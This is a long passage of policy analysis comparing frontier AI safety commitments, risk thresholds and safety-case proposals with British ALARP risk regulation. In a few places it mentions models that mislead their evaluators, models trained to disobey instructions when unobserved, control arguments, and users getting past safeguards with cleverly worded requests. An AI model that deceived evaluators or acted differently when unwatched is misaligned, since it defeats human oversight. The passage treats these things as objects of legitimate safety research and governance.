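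Ministers aimed to set thresholds for severe risk but did not undertake to define intolerable risk. A threshold for severe risk shows when a model needs safeguards, but not how much risk can remain once they are in place. That decision stayed with the companies. In 2026, ministers still had not set a threshold for cyber threats.

Companies agreed to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, the government of the country where they are headquartered. In a press release, the UK government said that developers would also take input from AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries had created to test advanced models. The commitments do not oblige companies to follow this advice.

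The emphasis on home governments also leaves out many of the people at risk. A model built in California could contribute to an attack in Kenya, but its developer did not promise to consult the Kenyan government. The commitments mention the public only in clause VIII, and a company could comply with that clause by explaining that the public has no role. In HSE's account of tolerable risk, by contrast, the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about it.

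### Comparison with the British bands

The commitments resemble HSE's tolerability-of-risk structure in using the word "intolerable" and in comparing residual risk with an upper limit. Clause IV makes no exception for a model with large benefits, so in this respect the limit is as strict as HSE's. HSE allows activities above its limit only in exceptional cases.

Below the limit, the commitments mostly stop resembling a requirement to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. Clause V comes closest to a duty to keep reducing risk, because companies must continually invest and look for further safeguards, but they have to find those safeguards only "as needed" to stay below the threshold. A company whose model is well below its threshold could turn down a cheap measure that would halve the remaining risk and still keep every numbered promise about thresholds.

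Signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, such as testing models for severe risks, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft, and rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. These practices apply however low the risk is, and they resemble the good practice that British inspectors look for. But a company that has adopted them does not have to keep adding measures until the next one would be grossly disproportionate. The only test of disproportion in AGORA's copy of the commitments is in clause VII, where it helps determine what companies can keep secret.

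The commitments name no broadly acceptable level of risk either.

| | HSE's structure | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | The regulator publishes it as a yearly risk of death | Each company sets its own, in a measure it chooses |
| Duty below the limit | Reduce risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate | Keep risk below the limit and follow the listed practices |
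| Broadly acceptable level | About 1 in a million a year | None |
| Who judges compliance | The dutyholder, then inspectors and the courts | The company |

A company could choose to treat risks as "adequately mitigated" only when they are ALARP, but the Seoul commitments do not require this.

Without the middle band, the position of the upper limit matters far more. Each signatory chooses its own threshold, and a signatory that sets a lenient one has no ALARP duty to reduce risk below it.

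### Attempts to define the thresholds

Five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to make the thresholds more specific in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published just before the Paris summit. The paper followed a roundtable and a workshop with people from industry, government, academia and civil society. It covers eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

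For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses their threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources, such as the internet and scientific literature. For deception, a model crosses the threshold if it can substantially and persistently mislead its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. They set these thresholds at a "substantial" rather than a "severe" increase in risk to leave a margin of safety. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to human expert level, because a developer cannot recall such a model.

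The Berkeley researchers also disagree with the Seoul approach to safeguards. Under clause IV, a company can release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards keep the residual risk low enough. The researchers argue that some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users can get around virtually all safeguards with cleverly worded requests or remove them with further training. This protects the public if the safeguards fail, but it gives a developer no credit for building better ones.

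Like Ziosi and colleagues, the researchers warn against judging a new model only by how much risk it adds beyond that of models already available. If each of eight successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, the risk more than doubles.

Their recommendations come closer to the British bands than the Seoul text does. They hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits. They would not treat every detectable increase in risk as intolerable, partly because that would discourage developers from using sensitive tests. But they say a small increase should still lead to more testing and investment in safeguards before it becomes substantial. This creates some pressure to reduce risks that are already below the limit, but the recommendations include no gross-disproportion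 test to determine when a developer has done enough.

The thresholds still lack numbers. The researchers define "substantial" only as "something greater than detectable", and their examples of more precise thresholds have placeholders such as "x%" instead of figures. Two evaluators could apply the weapons threshold to the same test results and disagree, the problem the British government had wanted testable observations to solve.

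Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on what they wanted from such thresholds and published the results through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in August 2025. About 70% of the invitations went to an OECD network of AI policy experts and the rest to other AI researchers. Of the 166 participants, 116 completed the survey, and a separate public consultation drew 45 people. The experts responded before most companies had published their frameworks, so their answers are evidence about the idea of thresholds, not about how companies have applied it.

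| What the experts were asked to rate | Average | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 | Companies need only explain what role outsiders have, if any |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce the response | 1.46 | No enforcement |
| Civil society should have input into thresholds | 1.28 | Not named among those to consult on thresholds |
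| Companies should pause if they cannot add adequate safeguards for a capability | 0.83 | Clause IV has a similar rule |
| Thresholds should be numerical, at least as ranges | 0.62 | Not required |

The first statement received the highest rating of all 98 in the survey. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored almost as high (1.54), and it applies directly to companies choosing their own. The experts cared much more about who could check a threshold than about whether it was numerical, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should include numbers. They also supported an ALARP duty below the limit, the part of the British structure that the Seoul companies left out.

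Private-sector participants were less keen on outside involvement. They gave an average rating of 0.50 to the statement that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else.

### Who checks compliance

The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator can penalise a company for breaking them. When the companies signed, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

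There was already reason to doubt that developers would keep their commitments. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in its 2024 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before Seoul. In March 2025, it counted twelve companies with published policies.

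METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, gives the same total and breaks it down by company. Four companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, making twenty. Ten of the original sixteen had published a framework, as had two of the newcomers, Magic and Nvidia. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax had not. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

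A published framework can still fall short of the commitments. Clause II requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds. OpenAI had not done so, according to *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Google DeepMind said it identified its thresholds through "ongoing analysis" but gave no details in its framework.

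Five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

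## Safety cases: proposals that developers must argue their systems are safe

A safety framework of the kind promised in Seoul covers every model a company builds, so publishing one does not show that any particular model is safe. From March 2024, several groups of researchers proposed that developers should write a safety case for each system, a document arguing that the system is safe, as British operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms do. Those operators must also reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a duty that the frontier AI proposals mostly left out.

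### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and illustrates each with a sketch for an imaginary language model.

| Part | What it contains | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The condition that makes the system safe enough | The chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year |
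| Argument | The reasoning that links the evidence to the objective | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause serious harm |
| Evidence | Test results, expert judgements and records | Capability tests, a report by outside testers, a forecast of later improvements |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, but only through the company's servers |

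A safety case must include an argument as well as evidence such as test results. A developer who reports that a model failed a biology test must also explain why a model that fails this test could not help someone make a weapon, and why the tests cover the main ways the model could do harm. Following best practice is not enough, because the objective concerns an outcome. A company that cites its own safety framework must therefore justify the framework's thresholds, which several Seoul signatories had failed to do.

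Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Nuclear regulators began to set goals and let operators show how they met them. The method spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

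Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits frontier AI because the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules, and because the few companies involved are rich and know more about their systems than any regulator. They also acknowledge that safety cases are long, technical, expensive to review and hard for the public to scrutinise, and that a verdict depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. There is little empirical evidence that the method improves safety, although most practitioners believe it does.

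### What the top claim requires

The objective, or top claim, of a safety case determines what a developer has to prove. If a developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 and estimates it at 1 in 50,000, a reviewer only has to check that estimate.

A safety case claiming that a risk is ALARP must estimate the risk and also account for the measures the developer did not take. The developer might have considered removing certain biology papers from the training data, checking users' identities or delaying the release by three months. For each measure it rejected, it would need to record how much the measure would have reduced the risk, what it would have cost and why that cost was grossly disproportionate to that reduction. Tests of the finished model cannot supply this record. Some measures were possible only before training began, so the developer has to write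 down its reasons as it makes each decision.

An ALARP claim can fail even when the risk estimate is right, because a reviewer may find a cheap safeguard that the developer overlooked or that someone invented after the developer wrote the case.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI system trained to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose can injure these patients. The original system recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Researchers then penalised sudden changes during training, and the figure fell to 8%. To claim that risk is below a limit, they would compare the 8% with a stated maximum. To claim that risk is ALARP, they would have to explain why they stopped at 8%, perhaps by showing that a heavier penalty made the treatment worse. They offer the result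 as evidence that tracing hazards back to training works, and do not argue that 8% is as low as practicable.

### Four definitions of "safe enough"

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed proposal for frontier AI. The top claim in a developer's safety case would be that its models, together with the software and staff around them, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe while in use. "Unlikely" means that the probability is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe might be billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, and the paper proposes lower thresholds for worse disasters. Under this definition, developers would have no duty to reduce the risk below the threshold.

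*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator set a separate limit for each category of risk and require developers to show that their activities stay within all of them. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The figures have no time period, so a developer could not tell whether they applied to one year or to a model's whole life. The paper does not mention ALARP, and it includes cost-benefit analysis only as one consideration in deciding which problems deserve priority.

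Buhl and colleagues describe the three bands of risk that other industries use and say that in the middle one, the ALARP region, "all reasonable mitigations must be implemented". This wording is looser than the British test because it omits gross disproportion, so a reviewer cannot tell from it how much cost is too much. Three of the five researchers also wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, and both papers treat ALARP as one possible objective among several. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad statements or capability thresholds and later ones to measure risk directly.

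Clymer and colleagues' example limit of 0.1% is 10,000 times more lenient than the 1 in 10 million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, if Clymer and colleagues' system stays in use for a year. The two limits apply to disasters of roughly similar size. Buhl and colleagues' limit is still 100 times more lenient than the Dutch rule for an accident with 1,000 deaths. Neither team recommends its number, so a regulator who adopted either proposal would still have to choose a limit.

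Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a "BIG" (balanced, integrated and grounded) safety case, which links several claims instead of using an overall number. The top-level claim is that the benefits of an AI system, its "tolerable residual risk" and its limits on human autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Another is that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its operational life. For a general-purpose model, the developer must show that its capabilities do not cause "unacceptable outcomes".

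Habli and colleagues call for proportionate risk reduction, but not in the sense of ALARP. They want safety weighed against other values such as privacy and fairness, with no stated presumption in its favour. They are stricter than ALARP about who bears the risk. A system fails their test if some group bears risk without any benefit, whereas an ALARP calculation can give the same result regardless of who benefits.

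| Proposal | Safe enough means | Reviewer | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe is below a threshold | A regulator or industry committee | Not part of the definition |
| Wasil and colleagues | Each listed risk is below the regulator's limit | A regulator | Not mentioned |
| Buhl and colleagues | An objective set by a regulator or the developer is met | An internal team, outside auditor or regulator | Described, not adopted |
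| Habli and colleagues | Residual risk is tolerable and fairly shared | Safety specialists, regulators and affected groups | Not mentioned; asks for proportionality |

### How a developer would argue the claim

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, which they explain with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). One could also argue that it is safe because the head of a security firm vouches for it (deference). For AI, deference means that the people judging a system rely on another AI system that they have good reason to trust.

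To make an inability argument, testers list the ways a model could help cause a disaster. They then design harmless tasks that need the same skills, and train the model further to bring out any hidden ability. If the model still fails the tasks, the developer can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. This argument fails if attackers think of a method the testers missed, or if the extra training does not reveal everything the model can do. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which they would measure by giving the model easier versions of each task.

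Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue at first that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, and to lose that argument as models improved. This has happened for cyberattacks, as Mythos Preview's success in the simulated network attack shows. Other arguments for safety are less developed. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

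Wasil and colleagues would also require evidence that developers understand their models. In one proposed test, a developer receives perhaps 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. Some have learned to disobey instructions when nobody is watching, and the developer must identify them by examining the models' internal workings. Wasil and colleagues also want organisational evidence, such as protection against theft, emergency plans and inspections of safety culture like those in nuclear plants.

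This evidence helps a reviewer judge how likely harm is, but not whether another safeguard would have been worth its cost. A developer could therefore make an excellent argument of any of the four kinds without addressing whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

### Burden of proof and review

Under all four proposals, the developer is responsible for arguing that its system is safe. Wasil and colleagues call their approach "affirmative" because a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. In Buhl and colleagues' proposal, the reviewer assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

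This differs from the burden on the mine owner in *Edwards*, who had to prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. A frontier AI developer would have to prove that the risk is low, which is harder when risk estimates are unreliable. But once it had, it would not have to justify leaving out other precautions.

The burden matters only if a developer faces consequences for failing to meet it. Under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, the developer could not go ahead. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking the case after release and to revoke the system's certification if new evidence undermines it. Buhl and colleagues recommend that companies commit not to release future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review, which leaves the decision with the company.

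A reviewer who reads only the developer's argument may not notice what it omits. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators fund independent experts to write an opposing "risk case". Buhl and colleagues mention the idea with approval. They add that other industries have found safety cases unreliable without a capable review body, and that a government may have to pay unusually high salaries to build one for AI.

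### Safety through the whole life of a system

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, all at York, contend in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that most of this work has borrowed the safety case without the engineering practice behind it. Habli also led the work on the BIG argument. They write that in established practice, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and revise it until the system is retired. Writing it helps them find hazards early, remove the ones they can and reduce the rest. Frontier AI researchers tend to start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing unacceptable.

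They compare AI development with aviation. Manufacturers test engines by simulating bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the case for its safety. For a language model, the decisions made before testing include which texts to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

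The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment and say only that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to start the safety case when they plan a training run, use it to find missing safeguards and keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it brief.

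They also reject two of Clymer and colleagues' recommendations. They argue that turning guidelines into fixed standards would remove the flexibility that justifies safety cases, and they point out that authorities including the British Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases.

In the process they recommend, a "risk owner" first tries to eliminate each hazard, then reduces what is left, and documents every action taken on the residual risk. The owner then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more. They illustrate this with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

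1. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely.
2. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to behave as intended, but this works imperfectly.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. The risk owner may then accept a side effect of the feedback training, which is that the model flatters its users more.

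Such a record comes much closer to supporting an ALARP claim than tests on a finished model do, because it shows why the developer went further at each stage. But it still leaves out the measures the developer rejected and what they would have cost. The worked safety case at the end of the paper has the same gap. Its top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is absolute, whereas a developer making an ALARP claim would acknowledge that some risk of catastrophe remains and justify not reducing it further.

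### When the possible harm seems infinite

Feakins and colleagues apply ALARP to the worst outcomes. A conventional risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If releasing a model carries even a negligible chance of human extinction, they write, the severity would appear to be infinite, which would seem to rule out any release. They propose that a risk owner might still deploy the system once further risk reduction becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

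The gross disproportion test does not work if the severity of the harm is infinite. The benefit of a safety measure is the reduction in probability multiplied by the severity, so any reduction, however small, has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to spend £1 trillion to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of the harm. It could not decide which measures to take first, because halving the risk and reducing it by a trillionth would have the same infinite benefit. It would also have to leave the model unreleased, since the income lost is finite, so the duty would amount to a ban.

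The limit returns if someone puts a bound on the harm. Suppose the worst outcome is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, and the value of preventing a fatality is again a round £2 million. The total is £16 quadrillion. The most a developer would have to spend on a measure, with a disproportion factor of 10, is then:

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Benefit | Most the duty could require |
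|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £16 billion | £160 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £16 million | £160 million |

The first sum could stop almost any release, while a large developer could easily pay the second. Nobody can estimate a safeguard's effect on the chance of extinction well enough to say which row applies. The £2 million figure is also doubtful at this scale, because it is based on what people would pay for their own safety and leaves out the loss of all later generations. Including them would make the total far larger.

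Feakins and colleagues may have a qualitative judgement in mind, since they discuss ALARP without any calculation. British inspectors usually judge qualitatively too, but they can rely on recognised good practice. Feakins and colleagues observe that frontier AI lacks the established standards that other industries have. Without such standards, little constrains a risk owner's view that more safety would cost too much, and the risk owner is likely to be a company that profits from the release.

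For the largest risks, HSE relies on its upper limit rather than on gross disproportion. A limit on probability can be applied even when the harm is unbounded, because it doesn't require multiplying by severity. Wasil and colleagues' limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control is one such limit. But if loss of control killed everyone, that probability would mean 80,000 expected deaths, and a developer just below the limit would have no duty to reduce the risk further. An ALARP duty below the limit would fill this gap only if a regulator also decided how large a harm to assume.

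### Greenblatt's objection

Another criticism, from Ryan Greenblatt's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), is that writing a safety case would put researchers in the position of defending a model when they should be looking for what is wrong with it. He expects this to be worse in practice because a company that failed to make a good case would very probably carry on anyway, and would press its staff to make the case look as favourable as possible.

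Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report collects the evidence for and against danger, including security breaches, misbehaviour by models, broken commitments, employees' opinions and questions that nobody has enough evidence to answer. It does not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and say publicly whether the company had removed anything important from the published version.

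Greenblatt raises the main counterargument to his own view. If companies control the evidence, a risk report may contain no compelling proof of danger, and readers may take that as permission to continue. If a safety case were required, the same lack of evidence would instead lead readers to conclude that the company cannot show its system is safe. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should lie with developers, but he doubts that a missing or poor safety case would persuade anyone to take strong action. He suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

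Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a safety case done badly. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. Feakins and colleagues say a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which is the work Greenblatt wants researchers to do.

The reply answers his complaint about the document better than his complaint about incentives. Paper safety also occurs in fields where safety cases are well established. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan criticised the aircraft's safety case on these grounds. According to Clymer and colleagues, the head of that inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, so that reviewers would focus on possible failures. This proposal is close to Greenblatt's view, and Feakins and colleagues dismiss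 it.

An ALARP claim would answer part of his objection, because a developer that has to list the safeguards it rejected must also describe the risk that remains. But it would also give the developer a new incentive to exaggerate what those safeguards would cost or understate how well they would work. An outside reviewer would still have to check the figures.

*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since committed to making safety cases. Anthropic has also produced risk reports, the first of which was 104 pages long, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

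### What public bodies did with the idea

Operators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail need a regulator's approval. Buhl and colleagues suggested that an AI regulator could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, without having the power to block a release. The regulator could use the safety cases to learn how the best developers manage risk, and could consult them after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent. Buhl and colleagues advised governments to consider using safety cases to enforce safety requirements once basic methods existed and the regulator had enough expertise.

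In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a series of projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. It reasoned that capability tests were enough for existing models, which were too weak to pose some of the most severe risks, but that stronger models would need other kinds of argument.

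AISI researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI then produced a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. AISI described it as a proof of concept and said that nobody yet knew the best way to write safety cases. A full safety case would also have to show that the company had a sound safety culture and properly trained staff. Feakins and colleagues found a basic fault in the template. It cites evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

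AISI later sketched a control argument with Redwood Research. Its later work also included *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, which gives guidance on using safety cases to put companies' frameworks into practice. Feakins and colleagues listed about a dozen safety-case papers and company policies from AISI, the developers and other research groups, and reported in 2026 that none of the work had been through formal peer review.

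## Think-tank frameworks that borrow from industrial risk management

Early in 2025, two European think tanks looked to older industries for ways to limit the risk from frontier AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, sets out a procedure for developers. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Both reports call for someone to state how much risk is acceptable, but neither would require developers to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

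### From a risk tolerance to a required safeguard

Campos and colleagues argue that developers' safety policies mostly ignore the existing literature on risk management and set no well-defined limit on risk. They warn that without a limit, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate. Their alternative has four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Stelling and colleagues later used these components to grade companies' frameworks.

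To identify risks, a developer starts from published lists and leaves out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Testers inside and outside the company then look for dangers missing from the lists. For example, a model that learned little about pathogens in training might still help an attacker who can feed it a large collection of papers. The developer then writes step-by-step scenarios of how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers do something similar with event trees, which follow a fault forwards to its consequences, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes.

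The analysis begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead describe an event and set a maximum probability for it. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

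The developer then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, usually a test score, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by counting how often users bypass a model's restrictions each month. The developer pairs the two, so that if the model reaches a given score, the safeguards must meet a given standard.

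In the paper's own example, which is fictional, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The developer must then maintain security level 3, a grade of protection against theft of the model, to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million of damage below 1% a year. (The published sentence has "below $500M", evidently a slip.) The reasoning would run as follows:

1. The company sets the tolerance at a 1% chance a year of damage above $500 million.
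2. It describes how a cyberattack would unfold and asks experts how much a model could help at each stage. They might say which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points.
3. It builds a test from such tasks, so that a score of 60% corresponds to a known increase in danger.
4. It works out how much protection would bring the risk back within the tolerance.
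5. It tests the model repeatedly during training and use. If the score reaches 60% before level 3 security is ready, development stops until it is.

Campos and colleagues give no arithmetic for the fourth step, but invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose thieves who obtained the model would have a 20% chance of causing that much damage within a year. The company must then keep the yearly chance of theft below 5%, because 5% of 20% is 1%. If level 2 security leaves a 15% chance of theft and level 3 leaves 4%, the risk is 3% under level 2 and 0.8% under level 3, so the company needs at least level 3. If a more capable model gave thieves a 40% chance of success, level 3 would leave a risk of 1.6% and the company would need stronger security.

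Fixing any two of a developer's risk tolerance, its model's capability and its safeguards determines the third. In theory, a company could offset greater capability by adding safeguards. But Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a company may have to limit capability to stay within its tolerance.

Treating the risk means putting the safeguards in place, including security against theft, filters on what a deployed model can read and write, and "assurance processes", which provide evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for language models. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management before the final training run, because good security takes a long time to build and release deadlines create pressure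 to compromise.

The weak point is linking a test score to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues concede that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance. Murray, of the SaferAI team, and other researchers tried to supply this link in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They first estimate how likely each step of a scenario is without language models, relying heavily on historical frequencies and past incidents, and then estimate what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to attacks such as phishing and ransomware against small firms.

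The method suits cybercrime because there is a long record of past cases. No such record exists for loss of control over an AI system, and Anterola and colleagues had too little evidence when they tried the method on biological weapons in 2026. In September of that year, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described quantitative links between capabilities and harm as a "critical need".

### What the frameworks require below the limit

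Campos and colleagues compare the risk tolerance to a budget that developers may "spend" in full. Under their framework, a company with a 0.8% risk and a 1% tolerance has done enough, even if a cheap measure would halve the risk. Under ALARP, the company would have to consider that measure. If a regulator extended the British test to economic damage, halving a 0.8% annual chance of a $500 million loss would be worth $2 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to $20 million a year on the measure.

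The budget also lets a company offset one risk against another. A developer that improves its cyber defences, for example, can use the freed allowance to build some other dangerous capability, so better safeguards need not reduce the total risk. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, but they give no rule for dividing it among competing developers. Cost matters mainly in setting the limit. A company whose tolerance departs significantly from the norms of other industries should justify the difference, perhaps with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

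Behrens and Özcan discuss ALARP as the rule Britain's nuclear regulator applies, but they expand the acronym as "As Low As Reasonably Possible". That wording suggests a stricter rule, since a safeguard can be possible and still cost grossly more than it is worth.

They present ALARP as one tool that mature industries use alongside numerical thresholds, and do not choose between the two for AI. They conclude by asking policymakers to define what counts as "safe enough", which a government could do with an ALARP duty or a fixed limit.

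Feakins and colleagues came closer to adopting the principle a year later, but their key wording is still permissive, since a risk owner "might choose to deploy a system regardless". This sets out when a developer may stop reducing risk but does not require it to keep reducing risk until then.

### Who would set the limit and check it

Behrens and Özcan found the same division of labour in all four industries they studied. Public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable, companies prove that they meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking after approval. The standard varies between countries, but every operator within a country faces the same rules. American nuclear operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, while the French limit is 1 in 100,000.

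They call the arrangement in AI an "inversion" of this practice, because companies define acceptable risk themselves and governments can test only the models that developers choose to share. The resulting policies differ. Under those in force in October 2024, Anthropic would have halted development of a model that could help a science student create a pathogen, while OpenAI would have halted only its deployment, although thieves can steal an unreleased model too.

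Campos and colleagues also believe that regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. Until then, they want developers to set and document their own after consulting the public. Developers can therefore use the procedure without any new law, but they still have a conflict of interest when they set their own tolerance.

| | Campos and colleagues | Behrens and Özcan |
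|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Regulators, with developers doing so in the meantime | Governments, ideally by international agreement |
| Who checks | The company's board and auditors, and independent third parties | Independent overseers within a regulatory system |
| If a developer cannot meet it | The developer stops until its safeguards are good enough | Not specified for AI; regulators elsewhere can withdraw a licence |
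| Duty to reduce risk below it | None | None stated |

Campos and colleagues propose that a company make a named senior manager responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer would challenge those managers but not make the risk decisions, and internal auditors would report to a board committee. Outside experts would review the company's tests and run their own. These checks could expose a bad decision, but the outside experts could not overrule it.

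Behrens and Özcan argue that rules need independent oversight, citing two Boeing crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed more than 300 people. Boeing had not shared critical information about an automated flight-control feature with regulators or pilots. The case supports their argument but also shows a weakness in the model they recommend. Aviation already had strict numerical limits and an experienced regulator, but these did not help while the regulator lacked information that only Boeing held. An AI regulator would have the same problem unless it could examine models itself.

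### ALARP in the international standard on risk assessment

Companies can judge risk using IEC 31010, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that describes about 40 techniques. Five of them are for evaluating how significant a risk is, and one of these covers both ALARP and the statutory wording "so far as is reasonably practicable" (IEC, 2019). Another is the frequency-number diagram, which plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. The Dutch limit on accidents with multiple deaths is a line on such a diagram.

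The descriptions appear in an "informative" annex, so a company can follow the standard without using ALARP. IEC puts cost-benefit analysis in a separate group, for choosing between options, although British law closely connects it with ALARP.

Ziosi and colleagues point to another technique in the standard, risk-bearing capacity, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. It suits a company deciding how much money it can afford to lose, but it is a poor guide to public safety because a rich developer could survive a $500 million disaster that ruined its victims.

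IEC also says its techniques work best in situations of moderate complexity where some information is available. For very novel problems with little past experience, it warns that conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful". It suggests combining several techniques to gain a partial understanding of such problems, then making a judgement in the light of society's values. Frontier AI fits the description of these novel problems well, so ALARP's inclusion in the standard is weak evidence that the principle would work for frontier AI.

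### Why developers use capability thresholds and marginal risk

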